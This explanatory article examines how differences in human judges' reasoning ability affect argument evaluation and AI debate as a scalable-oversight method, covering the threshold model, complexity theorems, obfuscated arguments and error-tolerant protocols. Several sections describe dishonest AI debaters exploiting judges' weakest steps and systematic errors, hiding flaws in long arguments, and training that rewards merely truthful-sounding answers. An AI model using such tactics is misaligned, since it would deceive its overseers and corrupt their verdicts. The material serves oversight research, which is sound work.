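# Differences in reasoning ability among human judges and the reliability of argument evaluation

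## What judging an argument requires, and how people differ in it

Argument evaluation means deciding whether the reasons offered for a claim support it. Jurors, voters, patients with conflicting advice from two doctors, and people paid by AI companies to compare a model's answers all act as judges when they decide which of the arguments presented to them is right. Some judges are much better at this than others. Psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars have long studied parts of that difference. AI researchers now study it too, because they hope that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves by listening to those systems argue.

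*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a debate that OpenAI researchers staged among themselves about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding inputs that make a logical circuit output true. Both debaters knew the field, and one was deliberately lying. The liar described a fast algorithm that shifts a little amplitude at each step from the starting state to the solution. Amplitudes are numbers that quantum mechanics assigns to the possible states of a system, and the square of an amplitude gives the probability of that state. The honest debater objected that probabilities must always add up to one, and that taking an amount from one amplitude and adding the same amount to another breaks this rule. The liar answered that total amplitude and total probability could both be conserved, and later that a measurement after each step would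 fix the problem. The honest debater replied that the contradiction occurs before the measurement, and the debate then ran out of time.

Imagine two readers of this exchange, neither of whom knows any physics. One tries it with numbers. Amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 have squares that add to 1; take 0.1 from the larger and give it to the smaller, and both become 0.7, with squares that add to 0.98. So the liar's rule fails. The other reader notices that both debaters sound equally at home in the vocabulary, remembers that the liar had an answer to everything, and picks the liar. (These readers are invented. Everyone who judged the real transcript picked the honest debater.)

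### The steps of judging

The second reader could have gone wrong at several steps, the first of which is understanding what the debaters claim. In an earlier debate in the same series, on whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal, the lay judge followed the whole debate but misread the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. For the quantum debate, the organisers let the judge interrupt with questions.

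The judge then has to hold both sides in mind at once. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* offers the hypothesis that readers of lower verbal ability form a good picture of what they read last but fail to connect it to what came before, so they lean towards whichever side comes last. Designers of experiments take the burden on memory seriously. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged written debates about short stories on a screen that kept every quotation from the story in a side panel, in story order.

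Checking the inferences is the step that most people mean by "reasoning". Some bad inferences are hard to catch because the conclusion does follow from the premise. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* gives the example that company controllers increasingly act as advisers to management, and therefore they increasingly take on a consulting function. The conclusion follows because it restates the premise, so a reader who asks only whether it follows will accept the argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes checks that can pass a false claim even when performed perfectly from good checks that a person performs badly. Asking only whether the conclusion of a circular argument follows is an error of the first kind. Getting the square of 0.7 wrong is an error of the second kind. Practice with arithmetic would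 fix that mistake, but it would not help a reader catch the circular argument about controllers.

A judge must also check whether a reply answers the objection. The liar's remark about measurement looked like an answer but did not address the objection, and a judge who only notes who spoke last will miss this. Some judges do not wait for a reply. In a third of the mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could attack the reasoning the judge had just settled on.

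The judge also has to do all this while wanting one side to be right. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, on a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). The researchers told them to be objective and consider only the quality of the justifications, but the participants still rated bad arguments higher when they favoured the conclusion.

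The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. When scores form the usual bell shape, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. These Finns rated fallacies 2.32 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so someone one standard deviation more accepting than average rated them about 2.69. A correlation measures how closely two things go together across people, from 1 (they rise in exact proportion) through 0 (no such relation) to −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises). Support for legal cannabis correlated 0.38 with the ratings of fallacies in favour of it and −0.60 with the ratings of fallacies against it.

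### Ability, knowledge, disposition and effort

At least four things affect whether a judge gets an argument right, so a mistake does not by itself show that the judge lacks reasoning ability. Reasoning ability is how well someone draws and checks inferences, as tests measure it, apart from what they know about the subject. Domain knowledge is what they know of the subject's facts and methods. Thinking disposition is their willingness to keep thinking and to reconsider. Effort is how hard they work on a particular argument on a particular day, for the pay offered.

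GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be "Google-proof", shows how much knowledge can matter even when people do not obviously lack ability. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks AI models' scores on it, experts with doctorates answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly despite having web access. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. Presumably the non-experts lacked a sense of which facts matter and how a specialist would combine them, which people cannot quickly gain by searching the web.

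The comparison is a limited guide to judging. It includes no reasoning tests, so it cannot show that the two groups were equally able, and nobody argued with the non-experts. A person who cannot find the answer alone might still recognise it when one specialist lays out the case and another attacks it, and much of the interest in debate comes from that possibility. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* distinguishes judging ability from knowledge and raises the hope that skill at evaluating arguments transfers between subjects even where expertise does not, but it leaves that question open.

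Marin and colleagues measured several thinking dispositions: need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking), intellectual humility (how easily they accept that they may be wrong) and actively open-minded thinking (in particular, the willingness to change a view when the evidence changes). They also counted cognitive reflection as a disposition, but it is defined as the ability to suppress an answer that springs to mind and is wrong. Someone can fail to show it because they lack the skill or because they don't take enough care. How strongly any of these traits is associated with better evaluation has to be measured, and the results are harder to interpret when a test mixes ability with disposition.

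*Relationship between Thinking Dispositions, Working Memory, and Critical Thinking Ability in Adolescents* describes dispositions as governing how people typically apply the capacities they have. Effort on a given day is more specific than a disposition, and an experimenter can change it. Michael and colleagues gave their judges a small point penalty for each further round of debate, to imitate the limited time of a real supervisor, so judges may have ended some of those debates prematurely to save points. Because effort depends on such conditions, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, asks anyone who publishes a human baseline to state how much time and which tools the participants had and, for full credit, how the organisers motivated them. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low human score reflects hard questions or unmotivated participants.

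More deliberation does not always change how people judge an argument. In *Reasoning about climate change*, deliberation affected how people rated arguments against the case for climate change but had no significant effect on their ratings of arguments for it. This may be because most participants had already met the supporting arguments and formed opinions of them. If so, time to think helps mostly with arguments that are new to the judge.

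### Producing an argument and checking one

The reader who tried 0.8 and 0.6 could not have invented the quantum algorithm or the objection to it, but checking took one line of arithmetic. *Beyond Static Snapshots* treats evaluation and construction as the two basic processes of argumentation. In its account, people evaluate an argument by asking whether the evidence supports the claim and whether someone has ignored another explanation. Constructing an argument requires them to find the evidence, put it in order and foresee objections.

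The usual explanation for why checking a solution is easier than producing one is that producing it requires search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) says that whoever produces a solution has to search a vast space of possibilities, while whoever checks one has a single candidate to examine. Anyone who can check can in principle also produce, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes, so the two tasks differ only in the effort of searching. Whether there is a general way to avoid that effort is the P versus NP question, which remains open in computer science. Memory shows a similar asymmetry, since recognising a name is easier than recalling it.

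The asymmetry does not always hold, at least among AI models, where researchers have measured it most directly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists cases in which it vanishes or reverses. On one set of factual questions, an AI model was no better at checking than at answering, which makes sense if the only way to verify a bare fact is to know it. The results in *Hard2Verify* (2025) look more encouraging. Three AI models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematical problems step by step, and consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. But a model that approved every step would agree with the human markers on exactly the steps that were right, so its two rates would be equal. Doing better than that shows only a little discrimination, meaning the ability to separate sound arguments from unsound ones, as opposed to a general readiness to accept them.

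Judging an argument is also harder than checking a sum because the flaw may lie in what the arguer left out. The judge then has to search for the omission as well as check the stated steps. A second arguer who wants to win can do that search for the judge.

### Accuracy, agreement and the gap

Judging accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Agreement is how often judges give the same verdict, and it is much easier to measure because nobody needs to know the correct answer. However, high agreement does not show that judges are accurate. If the last speaker is right half the time, two judges who always side with that speaker will agree on every verdict but be correct on only half of them.

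Discussion can make judges agree more while making them less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of judges deliberate after reading a debate. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched more often than minorities with the wrong one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions without them. Experimenters therefore use questions whose answers they know and the judges do not, and hope that the results carry over.

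A judge's level of ability is also separate from the gap in ability between judge and arguers. A club chess player judging which side stands better has the same skill whether the players are beginners or grandmasters, but the gap between him and them is different. The threshold model concerns the judge's level. It is the conjecture that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some level of ability and worsens those of judges below it. Other researchers study the gap, often measured in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which only the differences between players are meaningful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports earlier work of this kind on four games. At a fixed Elo gap, debate was the most successful of the oversight methods tested, and every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

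"Gap" can also mean either a difference in information or a difference in ability. Michael and colleagues let their debaters read a story that the judge could not see, a gap in information that would close if the judge were given the story. Carro and colleagues had a strong AI model argue and people without expertise in the topic judge, with no text reserved for the debaters. The model and the judges probably differed in ability, but they also differed in knowledge, so a result from this set-up cannot be attributed to either difference alone.

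### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, describes it as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably, for instance by giving the judge an AI assistant. The need already exists, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA in tests by Artificial Analysis, while the experts scored 65%.

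Debate is one such method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and can attack each other's claims, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* illustrates this with a choice of holiday, where one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first argues against Bali because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes two weeks, and the first has no further response. The traveller can follow the whole exchange without having known these facts beforehand. The underlying assumption, according to Michael and colleagues, is that debate favours truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

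Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time. This is deliberately harsh, since an ordinary AI assistant may well be right more often than that. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a milder version called open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If debate outperforms the harsh version, that doesn't show it would also outperform an adviser that is mostly honest.

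Human judges' verdicts matter because developers use them to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the original model is trained to produce outputs that score well. Anthropic named human feedback among the techniques it used to train Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Debate would also use human verdicts in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a setup in which a human judges the debates and the systems are rewarded accordingly. Michael and colleagues point out that if the people giving the scores cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training produces models that merely sound truthful.

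Training an AI system on a judge's verdicts makes the judge's errors worse than an ordinary error rate would suggest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that under optimisation, an AI system's remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose that a judge catches nine in ten bad arguments chosen at random. Each time the system is rewarded for a bad argument that the judge missed, it becomes more likely to produce that kind again. The share that the judge catches can then fall far below nine in ten, even if the judge has not got any worse.

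## Theory of a weaker judge deciding between stronger debaters

In theory, a weak judge can decide between strong debaters because the judge has to check very little of the argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes all the possible points, objections and replies about a question as a tree, which branches wherever a debater could have said something different. Even for a modest question, the tree is too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. Each debater attacks the weakest step in the opponent's case, the opponent has to defend that step, and the dispute narrows until it reaches a statement that the judge can check directly.

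A single line of debate can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments because capable opponents chose it. If the loser had a better reply at some earlier point, they would presumably have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate any of a professional's moves can still count the score at the end and learn who probably plays better.

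The rules of these debates are stricter than those of ordinary discussion. A debater who drops one line of argument for another concedes the debate, and a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, however many the opponent made. Judges may find this unnatural. For example, if Bob makes one moving point and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, Alice should win, but the judge may still believe the moving one.

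### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues support the argument with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists roughly equate this with being feasible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include playing perfectly in any game of limited length and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in PSPACE cannot be solved in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

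According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge whom optimal debaters will lead to the right answer in polynomially many turns. Working alone, such a judge can solve only polynomial-time problems. With one adviser who presents a solution, the judge can also solve problems whose solutions are easy to check (NP). Each further round of objection and reply lets the judge solve more problems, and if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE.

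Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting primes. In a small case, Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, Bob points to a half where her number is wrong, and she splits that half again.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claims for its two parts | True counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 15 in 1–49, 11 in 50–99 | 15 and 10 |
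| 50–99 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 6 and 4 |
| 75–99 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 | 2 and 2 |
| 88–99 | 2 in 88–93, 1 in 94–99 | 1 and 1 |
| 88–93 | 1 in 88–90, 1 in 91–93 | 1 and 0 |
| 91–93 | 1 at 91, 0 in 92–93 | 0 and 0 |

After six splits, Alice is committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge has done six small additions and has one number to test instead of 99. A range a billion times larger would need only about 30 more splits. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Alice loses if the judge divides correctly. But 91 looks prime, and a judge who stops after trying 2, 3 and 5 will give Alice the win. She may have steered her false extra prime to 91 for that reason.

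The theorem assumes a lot about the judge:

- The judge performs every check correctly, including the last one.
- The judge suits the problem. The theorem says that a suitable judge exists for each problem, which is different from saying that a given person is one.
- The judge waits for the end. In the holiday debate, a traveller who settled on Alaska as soon as the passport came up would be deciding too early.
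- The judge can trust or verify whatever facts the debaters finally reveal. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the judge never gets to see the coin.

The result also assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, and say that only experiments can settle whether people are good enough judges.

The theory requires reasoning ability from the judge but leaves most of the knowledge of the subject to the debaters. Irving and colleagues explain why with a debate about a long proof in an area of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debate comes down to four statements: the free functor from Set to Group is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; therefore the free functor from Set to Group is unique. One debater, Alice, accepts the first three and rejects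 the fourth. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues concede that readers will feel uneasy about this, and ask whether people are any good at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

A judge's memory may also be limited, perhaps to three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. The theorem still holds if the judge sees the debate through a small sliding window, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people who judge this way would make more mistakes.

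### A forty-step argument

Suppose an argument has 40 steps, and a judge evaluates each step correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that the judge evaluates all 40 correctly is 0.95^40, or about 0.13. If the debate narrows the dispute to one step, the judge has to evaluate only that step, and does so correctly with probability 0.95. For a judge who is right on each step with probability 0.80, these probabilities are about 0.0001 and 0.80.

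Misjudging a step doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose that half of the arguments are sound, the others contain one bad step each, and the judge rejects an argument if any step looks wrong. The better judge accepts fewer than 1% of the flawed arguments but also only 13% of the sound ones, because at least one of the 40 steps usually looks wrong. That makes about 56% of the verdicts correct. The weaker judge rejects almost every argument and is right 50% of the time. Without debate, the two judges therefore perform almost equally poorly, despite a large difference in ability. With debate they reach 95% and 80%, so debate helps both but widens the gap between them from 6 percentage points to 15.

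These figures assume that the disputed step is no harder to judge than the average step, but a dishonest debater will try to make it harder. They can attack the correct step in a sound argument that the judge is most likely to reject, or put a flaw in their own argument where the judge is most likely to miss it. The verdict therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on their worst step. A judge who is right 96.4% of the time on 39 steps and 40% of the time on the remaining one still averages 95%. If the debate ends on that one step, the verdict is right 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

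Irving and colleagues ran a small test in which two AI debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to an AI judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The lies that succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, while the judge's mistakes on random pixels had been spread more widely across the digits.

Adding judges improves accuracy when their errors are random, but can reduce it when they share a misconception. If each judge is right 80% of the time and errs at random, a majority of five will be right about 94% of the time. But if a common misconception makes each judge right only 40% of the time, a majority of five will be right only about 32% of the time. A debater can also deliberately exploit such a misconception.

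### One threshold or many

Irving and colleagues took the PSPACE result to indicate that, above some level of judge performance, debate is limited practically only by the debaters' capability. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell turned this into the threshold model, which treats debate as an amplifier. Some judges are biased but willing to adjust once someone points it out, and others can check facts but don't know where to look. An honest debater can help both, because the honest case will appear more consistent. Other judges welcome anything that reinforces their bias and ignore reasons to distrust a misleading source. A debater wins with these judges by exploiting their bias, so training on their verdicts could produce a malicious debater.

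Irving and Askell say that the model is only an intuition. The range between judges for whom debate clearly works and those for whom it clearly fails might be very wide. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them. If there is a threshold, Irving and Askell do not know which side of it people are on.

Their examples also mix ability with disposition, so someone could do well on a reasoning test and still judge worse with debate than without it.

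The forty-step example suggests that debate does better than chance once the judge's accuracy on the worst step passes 0.5, and better than the better judge's unaided verdict once it passes 0.56. That accuracy depends on the judge, the question, and how well the dishonest debater can find the judge's weak points, so the same person can be above these thresholds in an argument about contracts and below them in one about probability. Someone who is right 80% of the time on every step makes a better debate judge than someone who averages 95% with one step at 40%, even though the second person would score higher on any test of average ability.

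Paul Christiano's idea of a universality threshold gives some reason to hope for a single cut-off. Given enough memory and time, a very simple computer can run any program a supercomputer can, but machines below a certain level of flexibility cannot, however long they run. Christiano conjectures that, similarly, above some level of reasoning ability, a person with enough time, notes and help in dividing up questions could eventually work through whatever a much better reasoner can, while below that level extra time and help would stop making a difference. Amplification, which Irving and colleagues describe as a close relative of debate, relies on something like this, because a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers.

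If Christiano is right, the threshold is the same for every subject, as it is for computers. But universality concerns what a reasoner could work out eventually, with nobody interfering, whereas a debate judge has limited time and faces someone trying to cause a mistake. Anyone who can do long division could work out that 91 is 7 × 13, yet many would accept Alice's claim. Human judges, unlike universal computers, also make random errors and have favourite conclusions. So a person could be well above a universality threshold and still fall below the threshold for judging a particular debate.

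On balance, the theory suggests a separate threshold for each kind of question. A single threshold would be a good approximation only if the people who reason best on average also do best on their worst steps, across subjects. That might be true, for instance if good reasoners are quicker to notice when a question is beyond them, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

### Flaws that nobody can find, and refutations that take too long

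Even a perfect judge can fail if the honest debater cannot find the flaw in the opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion, containing a mistake that neither side can locate. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call it a major obstacle for this line of research, because the earlier protocols fail once debaters have realistic limits on their computing power.

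Prime numbers provide an example here too. Suppose the question is whether some enormous number is prime, and in fact it is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no divisor up to its square root, splits that range into a million blocks, and claims for each block that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of those claims is false. The honest debater can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and finding them may be hopelessly slow. Picking a block at random exposes the lie one time in a million. (In this case the honest debater could win by presenting the test itself. The problem is serious on questions where no such alternative exists.)

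The judge cannot fix this by siding with a critic who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about any sound argument that is long enough. Greater ability does not help either, because even a judge who never misjudges a step sees only the step the debaters show.

A related objection is that a short falsehood can require a long or unfamiliar refutation, even when the honest debater knows exactly what is wrong. Suppose that hospital A loses 2.9% of its patients and hospital B loses 8.1%, and a debater concludes that A is safer. Each hospital treated 1,000 patients. At A, 9 of the 900 patients with minor conditions died (1%), as did 20 of the 100 with serious conditions (20%). At B, 1 of the 200 patients with minor conditions died (0.5%), as did 80 of the 800 with serious conditions (10%). B has the lower death rate in both groups, and its overall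 rate is higher only because it treats sicker people. The dishonest debater can reply that the overall figures cover every patient and that the opponent is picking subgroups.

Narrowing the dispute doesn't help much in this case. Both debaters accept all the numbers and disagree about which comparison answers the question, so there is no smaller fact for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. Some arguments depend on methods the judge doesn't know, such as probabilistic reasoning, and the debater must first convince the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible. Differences in reasoning ability matter directly here, because one judge may grasp the point about subgroups in a minute while another never accepts it.

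### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Several later papers try to remove the unrealistic assumptions about the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires that the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, up to a constant factor, so convincing the judge takes little more computation than finding the answer. The number of human judgments does not grow with T.

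In outline, one debater writes out the whole chain of reasoning, the other points to a step, and a person judges that step. When an AI system drafts a long contract, for example, the human rater might see only a few sentences, however long the contract is. Obfuscation fails because the honest opponent has time to retrace the chain and find the flaw. This works only if the debaters can write out reasoning that people could in principle verify in full, given enough time. The argument about a million blocks doesn't meet this condition, because retracing it means searching for the divisors.

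*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscation more directly. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true but doesn't have to identify a false one, and the debate continues where the prover disputes an estimate. An honest estimator who suspects an error but can't locate it can therefore lower its estimates slightly across the sub-claims. This works if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims do not overturn it. The argument about a million blocks is very unstable, because a doubt of one in a million about each block is enough to overturn the conclusion, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely.

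Li and colleagues offer a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, Alice argues that most published papers on a question support some claim by saying that two thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half of the papers support the claim, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, he finds a misdescribed one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. Ten picks would expose her at least 94% of the time. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her case is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he can show that it is.

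In the general version, ρ measures how sensitive each stage of the argument is, and it equals 4 in the example with two thirds. If sub-claims are nested to depth d, one run of the protocol catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and depth 3, that is 1 in 64, whereas an exhaustive search with 99 sub-claims at each stage would have to check 970,299 branches. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do fundamentally better. Their guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The guarantee for the prover-estimator protocol holds only on average over many questions, and the honest side's winning strategy may depend on what the dishonest side does.

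Their model assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. A rough calculation shows how judging ability would affect the number of checks needed. Suppose the judge assesses each sampled paper correctly with probability 0.95. An honest Alice then fails 5% of the checks because of the judge's errors, and a lying Alice fails about 28%. With an accuracy of 0.80, the figures are 20% and 35%. Rejecting Alice at her first failure would be unfair to an honest Alice with either judge, but the organisers can count her failures over many checks. They will need more checks with the weaker judge because the two rates are closer together. At an accuracy of 0.5, both rates are 50%, so no number of checks can distinguish an honest Alice from a lying one.

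The protocol also assumes that the majority rule is sound. If 40 of the supportive papers reuse the same dataset, they are much weaker evidence than 40 independent results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may fail because nobody has a good method for combining evidence correlated in this way.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little of a debate the judge can read and still decide correctly. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, counting both the question's data and the transcript. For essentially all the problems that debate can settle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the size of the data, so a million bits of data would require around 20 queries. Any question whose answer depends on all of the data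 needs at least about that many, so there is little room for improvement.

Cross-examination reduces how much the judge has to read. Alice writes out every intermediate result of a computation. Bob points to one result that doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge checks it. For a computation with a million elementary operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which operation Bob means and 3 more to check it, one for the result and two for the inputs.

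Most of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look, and the final check is a line of elementary logic. Deciding whether a paragraph of an essay supports its conclusion is much harder, and counting bits doesn't capture that difficulty. The theorem also assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly. With a 1% chance of misreading each bit, the judge would read all 23 correctly about 79% of the time, and one mistake in the address would send the judge to the wrong operation. The judge would still be far more reliable than one reading a million bits at the same error rate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open questions, including whether a small number of queries is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power and when human judgments replace simple checks.

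### Errors that judges share

The protocols for debaters with limited computing power treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question it receives. Doubly-efficient debate allows the oracle's answers to vary at random, and a protocol can average out that variation by asking more than once. But the protocols define the correct answer to a problem as the one that a full procedure would reach using the oracle's answers. If people consistently believe that 91 is prime, a protocol for counting primes will efficiently reach a total that includes 91. The theorems therefore show how to save a judge's time and, under some conditions, how to compensate for noise, but not how to correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

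*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) tries to account for the judge's errors. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the judge's answers to up to a fraction ε of the questions with answers of his choice, so an honest Bob can cancel the errors that would have favoured Alice. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit.

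The drawback is that Alice will lose some debates when her claim is true. In the prime-counting example, let ε be 2%, so that Bob may overrule the judge on one number out of 99. If Alice falsely says there are 26 primes, Bob overrules the judge on 91 and wins, as he should. But if she truthfully says there are 25, he can overrule the judge on 97 and win again. The weaker claim that there are at least 20 primes would survive, because changing one answer can't bring the count below 20. An argument with this kind of slack can succeed even with a fallible judge, much as a stable argument can be judged correctly even when a debater can't find every flaw.

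The value of ε depends on which questions it covers. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters don't end their debates on a random sample of those questions, and might steer nearly all their debates into that 1%. Irving says that, for this reason, low error on ordinary questions does not make the procedure safe. Organisers can see which questions the trained debaters reach, but they would still have to assume that judges are rarely wrong about those questions.

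In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε for questions with no independent source of right answers. He also doubted that many important claims would survive the rule, because all the judgments relevant to one hard question may be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob could overrule every one of them. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, an option he described as "not amazing".

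Some researchers worry about judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit judges' systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showed that such errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and proposed juries of different kinds of people as a possible remedy. An experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives the concern some support, since manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and the limits of the judge's expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and complain that researchers have hardly examined the psychology behind these judgements. The conclusion of *An alignment safety case sketch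 based on debate* also depends on good human input, and on a solution to obfuscated arguments.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* assumes that the judge, a person questioning a single AI system, can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on the probability in each round that the check is inadequate and the probability that the person performs it badly. Reasoning ability would mainly affect the second probability. If a person has at most a 2% chance of performing each check badly, the chance of performing any badly in ten rounds is at most 20%. If the chance is 10% per check, the same bound is 100%, which is useless. The theory doesn't supply either probability, so applying it to real judges requires measuring how often they make mistakes.

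## How a layperson can rationally judge between experts

A judge who cannot check even the last step of an argument may still have good reason to believe one side, because the judge can also look for evidence about the people arguing. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), poses a harder version of the question, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other about their field. The novice has no opinions about the field, or doesn't trust those opinions enough to use them, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman asks whether the novice can still be justified in trusting one expert more than the other.

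Suppose that Nadia has cancer and knows no medicine. Dr Ames recommends a new drug, because it shrank tumours in more patients than the standard treatment did. Dr Burke recommends the standard treatment, and says that shrinking this kind of tumour doesn't make patients live longer. (The case is invented.)

Nadia should first make sure the doctors are answering the same question. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, describes how experts disagreed about surgical masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some said masks do not seal well enough to stop tiny viral particles, and others said they could at least help against spittle from coughs and sneezes. Both claims could be true. Ames and Burke really disagree, because Ames expects the shrinkage to lead to longer survival.

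Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that Nadia might use: the doctors' arguments, the opinions of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two doctors, the doctors' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Following an argument and watching someone argue

Nadia might believe Burke because she has followed his argument, has good reason to accept its premises, and sees that they support the conclusion. Goldman calls this direct argumentative justification. It is hard for a novice to get, because many of the premises are esoteric, meaning that only an expert can tell whether they are true. Nadia may not understand some of them. She may understand others, such as the claim that tumour size does not predict survival in this cancer, but be unable to check them. She will also struggle to tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, which is what the doctors dispute.

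She might instead infer from the way Burke argues that he knows more than Ames. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. In his example, one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence from the other, who offers none in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more. The novice then infers that this expert is probably right about the question.

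Goldman considers such a performance inconclusive evidence. He gives even less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without superior knowledge. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay high prices for a convincing demeanour, as they do in adversarial legal systems. The liar in the quantum computing debate also had a reply to every objection.

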